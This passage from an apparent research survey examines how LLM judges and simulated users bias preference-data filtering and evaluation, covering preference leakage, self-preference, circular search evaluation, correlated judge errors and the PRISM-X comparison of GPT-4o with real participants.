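Researchers can also judge a filter by the same rule it uses to remove data. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a transitivity filter to clean training data for LLM judges. Qwen2.5-Max compared answers from 14 language models to the same questions. Where Qwen's preferences formed loops, the filter ranked the answers by their number of wins and dropped the comparisons that contradicted the ranking. This removed about 20% of the data.

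Yu and colleagues trained small judges on either the full or the filtered data, then tested them on answers from seven other models. Filtering lowered the share of answers in loops from 64.3% to 50.5%. Dropping 20% of the data at random made almost no difference, so the filter does reduce loops. But a judge without loops can still prefer worse answers. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a loop, because lengths have a fixed order.

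Some loops also reflect real disagreement. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Nobody has made a mistake, but a filter applied to the majority labels would mark at least one of those labels as faulty.

Yu and colleagues also compared their judges with about 2,500 existing human labels on roughly 650 questions. With filtering, average agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, equivalent to about four questions. None of the five filtered training sets reduced agreement, so the small gain may be real. Qwen2.5-Max, the judges' teacher, agreed with people slightly more often (68.9%), but 68.0% of its answers were part of loops. The filtered judges were much more consistent.

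### A filter that only measures length

*AlpaGasus* (2023), an early model-based filter, had a similar problem with length. It filtered instruction data, in which each example is a prompt with a single answer. ChatGPT scored the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset, and the researchers trained a model on the high-scoring ones. GPT-4 then judged the trained model's answers.

*Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) kept only the 1,000 examples with the longest answers, regardless of quality. When language models judged the results, a model trained on these examples rivalled a version of AlpaGasus also trained on 1,000 examples. A similar rule worked fairly well on a dataset of about a million examples, tested with MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores out of 10. Mistral 7B scored 6.83 or 6.97 when trained on 1,000 long examples, depending on how the researchers sampled them, and 7.22 when trained on the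 full dataset.

A character count doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. If selecting answers by length works as well as selecting them by ChatGPT's scores, either longer answers in the dataset really are better or the judge rewards length. The paper's comments on sample answers fit both explanations, since they praise the long-answer model for its detail and call an AlpaGasus answer "shorter and less detailed". People may share this preference, as AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers did. The judge's scores therefore can't show that ChatGPT recognised anything beyond length, although the baseline doesn't prove the judge wrong. A human comparison of answers of equal length could show whether ChatGPT did.

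### Adding noise and then removing it

Other tests avoid the question of which labels are wrong by creating the errors themselves. The researcher flips some labels at random and shows that a noise-robust method recovers most of the lost performance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for one such method, robust DPO, where ε is the probability that a label is flipped and L is the ordinary DPO loss:

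L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why the formula works, suppose A is truly better than B. The label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. Averaging the formula over these two cases cancels the L(B, A) terms and leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(A, B) / (1 − 2ε), which equals L(A, B). On average, the model learns as if every label were right. But this holds only if every label has the same chance of being flipped. The simulated errors were made that way, so testing the formula on them is another inverse crime.

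Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, built a filter for labels from the users of a chat product. Each user sees answers from a strong and a weak model. Attentive users should usually pick the strong model's answer, while careless ones should pick it about half the time. A user with attentiveness η picks it with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), where μ is the share of people who prefer the strong model's answer. The filter estimates η from each user's choices and removes the least attentive users.

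Cai and Li had no real users, so they simulated 400, each with 50 labels. With probability η, a simulated user picked the response that a Skywork reward model scored higher, and otherwise picked at random. In one setting, 80% of users had an η of 0.98 and the rest had 0.2. When the reward model scored the strong model's answer higher 98% of the time (μ = 0.98), the attentive users picked that answer about 97% of the time and the careless ones about 60%, so the two groups were easy to separate. Across four settings, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by 1 to 6 points. When both answers came from the same model, the filter couldn't tell attentive users from careless ones, and the win rate stayed at 59%.

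These results show that the method can recover attentiveness when users behave as it assumes. However, a real user who reads carefully but prefers the weak model's shorter answers 40% of the time would look just like a careless user, and the filter would remove a genuine preference. Cai and Li usefully tested the filter when its assumptions about the distribution of attentiveness were wrong. They also suggest letting attention vary with the prompt, since people may skim long answers.

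### What is known about real errors

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that the chance of a labelling error depends on the content, and estimates it separately for each pair. A uniform correction works badly for such errors because it assumes the same error rate for every pair. Suppose annotators get 5% of easy pairs and 45% of hard pairs wrong, and half the pairs are hard, so the average error rate ε is 25%. Correcting the observed share p of correct choices with the uniform formula (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε) changes 95% on easy pairs to an impossible 140%, and 55% on hard pairs to only 60%. If most annotators prefer a wrong answer, for instance because it sounds confident, a uniform correction will increase that answer's share.

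Estimates of error rates also vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the rate for most human labelling at 5% to 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39% for Anthropic-HH and only 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. For Anthropic-HH, *RLTHF* treated 25% of labels as wrong because a reward model trained on the dataset disagreed with them. Without human verification, such estimates may include correct labels that reflect preferences a model failed to learn.

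*RLTHF* flipped those labels and used the result as the ground truth in all its experiments. Flipping raised the DPO model's win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on Anthropic-HH and from 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries. This affects the paper's comparison of human and GPT-4o labels, because the "human" labels had already been filtered. With the original human labels, the lead over GPT-4o's labels on Anthropic-HH shrinks from 6.5 points to 1.8. The higher win rates suggest that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled, although a model judged those win rates too.

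PrefCleanBench tests robust DPO without artificial flips. On the unfiltered data, models trained with robust DPO received lower URM scores than those trained with ordinary DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.2 against 6.0 on Anthropic-HH. The committee filter improved the robust DPO models on every dataset, so filtering still helped even with the robust loss. A different ε might have worked better, and URM's scores might not match human judgments. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that success on random flips carries over to real datasets. Yeh and Li point out that wrong labels are only one source of unreliable data, and correcting a label can't fix a pair in which both responses are harmful.

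### Telling a good filter from a shared bias

A filter and its judge may agree because both are right, as when both reject an answer with an arithmetic error. But they would also agree if both favored longer answers.

To tell these explanations apart, people can label pairs that the filter disputes, without seeing the original label or the filter's decision. The filter is finding real errors if people mostly agree with it, and imposing its own preferences if they split evenly or agree with the original label. The sample has to come from the disputed pairs because a filter that disputes 5% of a dataset can change overall agreement with people by at most 5 points. With 200 disputed pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish a filter that is right 92% of the time from one that is right 57% of the time. One label per pair would cost $20 to $140 in total,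 at the $0.10 to $0.70 per label that Liu, Zeng and colleagues report.

Correct labels don't guarantee a better assistant, since a filter might remove difficult prompts along with the errors. To test whether filtering helps, people would compare answers from a model trained on the filtered data with answers from a model trained on an equally large random sample of the original pairs.

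## Judges related to the data they score: preference leakage and search evaluation

In PrefCleanBench, URM scored models trained on data filtered by models related to URM, and it is hard to tell how much that raised the scores. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect in a controlled experiment. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a model because the judge is related to the source of that model's training data. The trained model, or student, learns patterns from the data, and the judge gives those patterns higher scores.

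### Measuring the leakage between two judges

Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate student copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used the base versions of both models so that the students would not start with behavior learned from another assistant. All three teachers then judged every pair of students on two public question sets, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

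The preference leakage score compares two judges, A and B, on their own two students. Let W_AB be the win rate that judge B gives A's student against B's student, and let M_A be the average of W_AA and W_AB. With W_BA and M_B defined in the same way for B's student, the score is:

score = ½ [(W_AA − M_A) / M_A + (W_BB − M_B) / M_B]

If judge A gives its own student a 70% win rate and judge B gives that student 50%, the mean M_A is 60% and A's term is (70 − 60) / 60 = 17%. Without ties, B's student gets 30% from judge A and 50% from judge B. The mean is 40%, so B's term is (50 − 40) / 40 = 25%. The score is the average of the two terms, 21%.

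Without ties, the formula simplifies to g / (4m(1 − m)), where g is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student and m is the average of those win rates. This is close to g unless one student is much better than the other, so a score of 20% means that replacing one judge with the other changes the win rate by roughly 20 points.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred the Mistral model trained on its own data to the one trained on Gemini's data on 55.1% of questions, while Gemini preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's data on only 36.8%. The gap is 18.3 points, and the preference leakage score is 18.4%. A researcher choosing between the two sets of training data would have picked GPT-4o's if GPT-4o were the judge and Gemini's if Gemini were.

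The table gives scores averaged over the two question sets. Li and colleagues added the pairs with Claude in a later experiment.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
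| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The scores varied by only about a point when Li and colleagues repeated the main experiment three times. Rewording the judge's instructions changed them more. On Arena-Hard, it raised the score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

The scores near zero don't show that the judges were unbiased. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave their students almost the same win rates, which would happen if neither judge was biased, but also if both had the same bias.

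### How close the relationship has to be

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and judge, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

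The second row describes an inherited relationship. A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote new answers, a second Mistral model was trained on those, and GPT-4o judged the second model's answers. The extra step removed little of the leakage, even when the prompts were new. This matters in practice because public datasets often contain text from models trained on other models' output, and developers seldom document the whole chain.

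The drop to 2.8% for older series may overstate the benefit of using a more distantly related judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges, and random errors pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the score even if the underlying preference is just as strong.

When Li and colleagues mixed a teacher's answers with human-written answers or with answers from many other models, the preference leakage score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller students generally had higher scores within each model family. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly the features that recur in every answer, such as format.

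### Labels leak less than written answers

In the experiments so far, the teacher wrote the answers that the student learned to imitate. Li and colleagues also tested teachers that only labelled pairs, as simulated annotators usually do. They trained Mistral on human-written answers and had it write two responses to each prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini each labelled the pairs, and the researchers used DPO to train one student on each set of labels. The leakage score was 5.2%, down from 23.6% when the teachers wrote the answers.

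The difference makes sense because a written answer gives the student hundreds of words in the teacher's style, whereas a label only marks which of two answers in the student's own style is preferred. The two annotators also agree on many pairs, so their students learn from some of the same data. Simulated annotation is therefore a milder form of circularity than training on a model's answers and letting that model judge the result.

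However, 5.2% can understate the problem. The score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and many data methods differ by less than that. In AlpacaFarm's simulation, for example, PPO led best-of-1024 by 1.8 points. Many preference datasets also contain answers by strong models, so DPO on them trains the student on the models' text as well as their labels.

More importantly, the score detects only preferences that GPT-4o and Gemini don't share. If both rate long answers higher, their labels will train both students to write at length, both judges will rate those answers highly, and the score will be zero. If every judge had the same preferences, comparing two related students would also have missed most of the gap between PPO's simulated and human scores in AlpacaFarm.

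### How a judge can favour a student it doesn't recognise

Li and colleagues tested whether leakage occurs because judges recognise their students' writing. They asked each judge whether a response came from its own student, and accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. But BERT, a small language model they trained to sort responses by student, was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The teachers had evidently passed on consistent features to their students' writing, and a judge can respond to such features without being able to identify their source.

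To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen 3 8B, rewrite the responses while keeping their content. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed style, to 9.8% when it removed formatting, and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. For Llama and Gemini, removing style or formatting cut the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, while changing the wording barely affected it. Some of the reduction probably comes from having one model rewrite everything, which makes any two texts more alike. But the small effect of rewording on the Llama and Gemini pair suggests that rewriting alone doesn't explain all of it.

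A judge may prefer text that is more predictable to it. *Who Judges Matters* found that judges favour models of their own family, and that they assign text from those models about twice the probability per token that they assign to text from other families. Adjusting for this difference cut the same-family effect by 61%. This is only an association, since good answers may also be more predictable. But a preference for predictable text would explain how leakage can occur without the judge recognising its student's writing, because training on a teacher's answers should make a student's writing more predictable to that teacher.

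### Which judge is right?

The preference leakage score shows that two judges disagree and that each favours its own student, but not which judge is wrong. In the AlpacaEval example, if people preferred GPT-4o's student 55% of the time, GPT-4o's verdict would be right and the entire gap would be Gemini's error. If people preferred it 37% of the time, the entire gap would be GPT-4o's error. Without ties, both terms of the formula contain the same 18.3-point gap, so the score can't separate one judge's error from the other's.

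Li and colleagues used human labels in two further analyses. In one, three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' majority votes, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This ranking is rough because it rests on only 100 questions. One human label on each of 200 questions could distinguish 55% from 37%, and would cost about $60 at AlpacaFarm's price.

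For the other analysis, they had GPT-4 judge existing human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model that had learned from GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Among the pairs where people preferred the other response, they measured the share in which GPT-4 wrongly picked the related model's. They then subtracted the share of the opposite mistake among the pairs where people preferred the related model's response. A judge whose mistakes favour neither side scores zero.

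| Method | Error measure |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Separate corrections for different contexts | 7.3 |

The warning probably failed because the judge couldn't recognise which answers came from related models, and so couldn't discount them. Paraphrasing also failed, although removing style had reduced leakage in the earlier experiment. The method that worked estimated the judge's bias on similar held-out comparisons and adjusted its verdicts to match, so it requires data resembling the cases it will correct. The table has no figure for an unrelated judge on the same pairs, so part of the 17.8 could be a bias that many judges share, such as a preference for the length or layout of Vicuna's answers.

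Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on public leaderboards. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. This is weak evidence because it covers only three models and the two leaderboards use different questions.

### Self-preference after allowing for quality

Research on self-preference faces the same difficulty, because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, addressed this with human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models. They fitted this equation to the scores that each model gave:

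judge's score = leniency + b × human score + s (if the answer is its own) + f (if it comes from the same family)

They also allowed for differences between the qualities being rated. The leniency term prevents a generous judge from looking biased, and s measures the bonus a judge gives its own answers at a given level of human-rated quality. The bonus was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own model families.

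The regression uses human ratings to correct for quality, but the raters' agreement was low on average (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect), although it was higher for helpfulness and completeness. A regression under-corrects when its measure of quality is noisy, so if GPT-4o's answers really were better than average, the estimate of self-preference would include some of that advantage.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found a larger problem in earlier studies, which counted how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was wrong or inferior. A judge that couldn't answer a question well may also be unable to judge other answers to it. The paper therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how much less often the judge voted for it.

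Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, gave its own inferior answers 37.6% of its vote on AlpacaEval questions, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across their experiments, such uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. The remainder can still be large. On the same questions, the excess was 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B, and among Qwen 2.5 models it grew from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 11.9 points at 32 billion. This trend is worrying because researchers tend to choose large models as simulators.

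Those AlpacaEval results are also circular, because other language models judged which answers were inferior. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) introduced this panel of "gold judges", made up of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, to measure self-preference. If the panel undervalues something that people like in Qwen's answers, a reasonable vote by Qwen for its own answer counts as bias.

Uncertainty is a less likely explanation for preference leakage. It can pull a judge's win rates towards 50% but not past it, and GPT-4o and Gemini each preferred their own student on more than half of the AlpacaEval questions. *Who Judges Matters* also provides some evidence that differences in answer quality don't explain the same-family effect. On comparisons where two human annotators agreed, adjusting for their verdict left the effect almost unchanged (0.370 before and 0.382 after, in log-odds).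 A preference for related models therefore seems real, but smaller than early studies of self-preference suggested.

### A judge inside the search engine

Research on search engines offers a clearer test, because some systems have contained the same judge that evaluated them, and people have scored the results too. A search system returns a ranked list of passages for each query, and people traditionally grade how relevant the passages are. At the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where teams run their systems on shared queries, an LLM judge called UMBRELA also graded passages. The organisers found that ranking the systems by UMBRELA's grades closely matched ranking them by human grades, and concluded that UMBRELA could replace people.

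Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disputed this by simulating what would happen if every team adopted the judge. They reordered each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades and kept the original order for ties. The reordered lists were consistently better under human grades. For a real entry, one team had reordered a baseline system's results with a similar LLM prompt, which moved it from ninth to fourth place in the human ranking. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz cites a similar gain from a judge that grades several criteria, and stresses that such gains are real because people measured them.

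When UMBRELA also evaluated the reordered systems, it scored twelve of them above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while human grades put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. The judge's ranking of systems also moved away from the human one. Kendall's τ measures agreement between the two rankings as 1 − 2d, where d is the share of system pairs they put in opposite orders.

| Systems compared | τ, original systems | τ, reordered with UMBRELA |
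|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five reordered systems, τ was −0.40, so the judge and the human graders disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs.

The pattern is different for the top 20 systems than for the top 60. The judge already disagreed with people on 24% of the top-20 pairs before any reordering, and circularity raised this only to 28%. Circularity therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement about the best systems, which is where researchers look for progress. Some of that disagreement may come from noise in the human ranking, since people graded only 27 of the 301 queries.

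The simulation is also an extreme case because the systems used the same grades that later evaluated them, which is closer to copying an answer key than to sharing a model with the judge. Reordering also made the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank whether or not the judge is biased, but that similarity doesn't explain the inflated scores. A real entry shows that a system can get an inflated score without copying the grades. Clarke's team built one system to exploit the evaluation, using GPT-4o with a published grading prompt to select and order passages from 15 preliminary searches. It came fifth in the automatic ranking and 28th in the human one.

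Dietz argues that this will happen gradually without anyone trying to cheat. Researchers validate a judge on systems that don't contain one. Developers then add the judge to their systems because it improves them, and the validation no longer covers the systems in use. Dietz calls this a co-adaptation spiral and recommends collecting new human judgements on current systems in every evaluation cycle. Ensembles, hidden labels and varied prompts offer limited protection, since developers can build those into their systems too. Dietz's position paper doesn't measure how fast this happens, but the simulation supports the central step of the argument.

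The same reasoning applies to preference data. An LLM judge can be good at labeling or filtering the data, and people may well prefer the resulting model. But because the judge labeled or filtered the data used to train that model, its score for the model is no longer informative.

### Does a different model family solve the problem?

The usual defence is to choose a judge from a different family. *DoGMaTiQ* provides one test of this. It scores reports by checking whether they answer a list of questions written by a language model. Of the 59 report-writing systems it ranked, ten used a method that generates similar questions with Llama. When Claude wrote the list, the ranking of systems correlated with a ranking based on human-written questions at τ = 0.734. When Llama wrote it, τ was 0.319, and the ten Llama systems had inflated scores.

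This result supports changing families less strongly than it appears to, because Claude also wrote better questions for this purpose, ones that fitted the readers' stated needs more closely. Claude's advantage also partly disappeared in a stricter comparison, against rankings in which people both wrote the questions and checked the reports. There, τ was 0.505 with either model, and Claude led only on a version of τ that gives more weight to the top systems (0.383 against 0.287). The researchers expect that Claude's scores would be inflated too if the ten systems had used Claude. A test with Claude-based systems would separate the effect of family from the effect of quality.

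Using a judge from a different model family also helps only with errors that the families don't share. In Kim and colleagues' data on wrong answers, two models made the same mistake at an average rate of 60% on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Coming from the same company raised those rates by only 2 and 7 percentage points, respectively, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. Their third dataset contained ratings of how well a CV suits a job, which are more like preference judgements. There, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because both models' errors were calculated by subtracting the same human rating and so share any error in it.

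*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether judges favor models that make similar mistakes to their own. It compared nine judges' scores for 39 models with a measure of how similarly each judge and model answered questions, adjusted for accuracy. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Excluding a judge's own model from a leaderboard is therefore not enough to remove this bias, because a model from another company may resemble the judge just as closely.

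Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much errors overlapped among nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, and their answers were checked against the majority of 100 human labels for each item. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones under the formula for correlated votes. The correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. The three most similar pairs were all models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges.

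Ambiguous items, on which people also disagree, could explain only some of this overlap, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item would be worth four to six independent votes. On a set of preference pairs with known answers, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes, and family mattered somewhat more, adding 0.11 to the correlation.

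*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found a larger benefit from mixing families. The average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. The panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge, but it was worth only 2.6 independent votes. At a correlation of 0.34, the formula caps the total at 1 / 0.34, or about three, however many families a researcher adds.

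Repeating the evaluation with a judge from another model family is still an easy and useful check. If the ranking of two data methods reverses, as it did for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, at least one judge is wrong and the researcher knows to collect human judgments. If the ranking stays the same, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

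## PRISM-X and the agent studies: simulated users beside the people they stand for

An LLM judge reads existing conversations. A simulated user is a simulated annotator that also plays the person's part in the conversation, so it influences the responses it later judges. Developers use simulated users to test assistants that hold long conversations, adapt to individuals or carry out tasks such as changing a flight. In three studies from 2026, people went through the same experiments as the models that stood in for them.

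### Four models judged by returning participants

Personalised training adapts a model to each user's own preferences. Researchers had mostly tested it on simulated users, even though its purpose is to suit particular people. *PRISM-X* tested it on the people themselves. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot responses for a public dataset called PRISM, and had described their values and how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to judge four models:

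- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta released it.
- The pooled model was the same model after DPO on the PRISM preferences of all users together.
- The personalised model also learned a short code for each user, ten tokens long, which goes in front of that user's prompts. Its training loss averaged two DPO terms, one with the user's own code and one with a code shared by everyone.
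- The prompted model had no extra training. It read a written description of the user, which contained either basic demographics or a fuller profile by GPT-4o.

Participants didn't know which model was which. In each of four trials, they typed one opening message, picked the best of the four responses, and then talked to all four models for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The trials covered a free choice of topic, personal values, a controversial subject and emotional wellbeing.

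On a 100-point scale, the personalised model's average rating was 5.78 points above the generic model's, the pooled model's was 4.33 points above it, and the prompted model's was 3.61 points below it. Personalised training beat pooled training by only 1.46 points, and the participants' rankings showed no significant difference between the two. Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group's preferences, and tailoring the model to each individual added little. Length explains part of the benefit, since the fine-tuned models wrote longer responses and people tended to choose longer ones. After an adjustment for length, the personalised model still had a significant lead over the generic one.

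Judging by the reported margins of error, a repeat study would need about 60 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the personalised model's lead over the generic one, and about 880 for the same chance of detecting its 1.46-point lead over the pooled model. The participants earned £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average, so their pay would come to about £620 in the smaller study and £9,200 in the larger.

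### GPT-4o ranks the same models

The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using a prompt that contained the person's demographics, stated preferences for AI and description of their own values. This technique is called persona conditioning. In the transcript condition, GPT-4o read the four conversations from one of the person's trials and ranked them. In the conversation condition, it received the same instructions as the person, talked to all four models itself and ranked them. This is closer to normal practice, because real transcripts exist only if people have already taken part.

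To compare overall results, the researchers converted each set of rankings into a strength for every model using the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. The probability that a model comes first is its strength divided by the total strength of all four, and the same rule applies to second place among the remaining three. The simulated strengths correlated with the human ones at 0.99 in the transcript condition and 0.98 in the conversation condition.

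With only four models, these correlations depend mostly on the gap between the two fine-tuned models and the other two. In their opening choices, participants picked the personalised model's response 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the generic model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. A simulator that gave the two fine-tuned models equal shares, but matched the participants on the other two, would still have a correlation of 0.98 with these figures.

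In the transcript condition, the pooled model ranked above the personalised one, reversing the human order. The conversation condition matched the human order. People's own rankings barely separated the two models, so the reversal isn't clearly a mistake and the match may be luck. But a paper that proposes a personalised training method has to show that it beats pooled training, and the two simulations produced opposite results on that comparison. Despite AlpacaFarm's high rank correlation, there is similar doubt about whether its simulation correctly ranks methods that perform almost equally well.

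Simulated users may also undervalue personalised training, because GPT-4o had only a written profile of each person, while the personalised model had learned from that person's ratings. If the ratings reveal tastes that people didn't put into words, the model can satisfy those tastes, but a simulator with only the profile can't reward it for doing so.

By the same reasoning, simulated users might have overvalued the prompted model, since it worked from a similar profile, sometimes one that GPT-4o had written. That would have been circular validation. It didn't show up in the rankings, where GPT-4o put the prompted model last in both conditions, as people had.

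### Predicting one person's favourite

The researchers also compared GPT-4o's ranking of four models with the person's own ranking in each of 1,855 trials. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the statistic Clarke and Dietz used for search systems. The average τ was 0.22, which means that the two rankings put about 61% of the model pairs in the same order.

| Source of the ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the person's order | Trials with the person's favourite first |
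|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the real transcripts | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

Chance is too easy a standard because some models were more popular than others. The odds ratios from the participants' final rankings imply that the personalised model was the favourite in about a third of trials. A simulator that always picked that model, knowing nothing about the person, would have been right about as often as GPT-4o was after its own conversations. The 40.1% in the transcript condition is higher, but the transcripts include the person's own messages, which can contain thanks, complaints or signs of boredom. An ordinary simulation has no such clues.

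A simulator can produce good overall results without any information about individuals. If it ignored the profiles and drew each favourite at random, using the models' overall popularity as the probabilities, its overall results would match the human ones almost perfectly, but it would pick the right favourite in only 27% of trials. That may be good enough for choosing one model for everyone, but not for testing personalised methods, where each simulated user's choices have to resemble those of a particular person.

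The researchers got the 68.8% in the table by turning each person's 0–100 ratings into a ranking and comparing it with the ranking that person gave in the same trial. It shows how consistently people answer in two formats within a few minutes, about conversations they have just had. Retesting the same people a month later would probably have shown less agreement, so the figure may set too high a standard for a simulator. It is especially unsuitable for the conversation condition, because GPT-4o was judging conversations that the person never saw. A fairer standard there would be how often a person has the same favourite in two separate trials.

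People's behaviour also predicted their stated favourites poorly. The model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, matched the favourite they named only about 30% to 39% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy was similar, so its errors partly reflect how hard these preferences are to predict. Even so, the transcript condition fell far short of the participants' own ratings.

### Differences in behaviour

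The researchers showed the four models in random order, so each position should have been ranked best about 25% of the time. People ranked the first-listed model best in 24.1% of trials and the last-listed in 28.6%. GPT-4o did so in 33.8% and 15.0% of trials when given the real transcripts, and in 44.9% and 7.2% after its own conversations.

Because the order was random, this bias largely cancelled out of the models' overall strengths. But in any single trial it still pushed GPT-4o towards a model for reasons unrelated to the person, which helps to explain why it predicted individuals so badly. If an experimenter had always listed a new method first, the bias would have given that method a large advantage.

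People and simulated users both tended to favour longer, more specific and more flattering responses, to about the same degree. A simulator can therefore match people's biases about the text itself while being far more sensitive to the order of the responses.

The messages GPT-4o wrote as the user were much less realistic. GPT-5.4 graded the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. Simulated users averaged 3.41 for flattering the assistant, compared with 1.18 for people, and 2.27 for natural writing, compared with 7.28. They also repeated details from their profiles far more. GPT-5.4 gave similar scores to model responses when it graded them again. This doesn't prove that people would agree with its scores, but a five-point gap in naturalness is unlikely to be an artifact of the grader.

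GPT-4o also chose from a narrower range of topics, often general policy debates such as remote work or universal basic income. Only real people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and news from after GPT-4o's training. Simulated users differed especially little in conversations about emotional wellbeing, the subject on which real people varied most. But topic choice probably explains little of GPT-4o's poor accuracy, because a version that began with the person's real opening message was about as accurate as the one that chose its own.

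These differences changed how the tested models behaved. With simulated users, their responses scored 0.41 points higher for flattery, 0.85 for specificity and 1.25 for taking clear positions. When a person became more flattering, the model tended to flatter more in its next message, and the person then did the same, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model flattered less. Fine-tuning on the PRISM preferences had made the models more flattering, so a developer might want to know whether flattery escalates during a conversation, and testing with simulated users would have shown the opposite of what happened with people.

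The researchers point out that they tested a simple persona prompt on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and that better methods exist. They recommend randomising the order of responses, starting conversations from current news and adjusting simulators to write more like people.

### Customer-service agents with real customers

Simulated users also help measure whether agents complete tasks. In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent works for an online shop or an airline and can look up and change customer records. A language model plays a customer with a specific request, such as returning an air purifier. The agent succeeds if its replies contain the required information and the database ends in the correct state.

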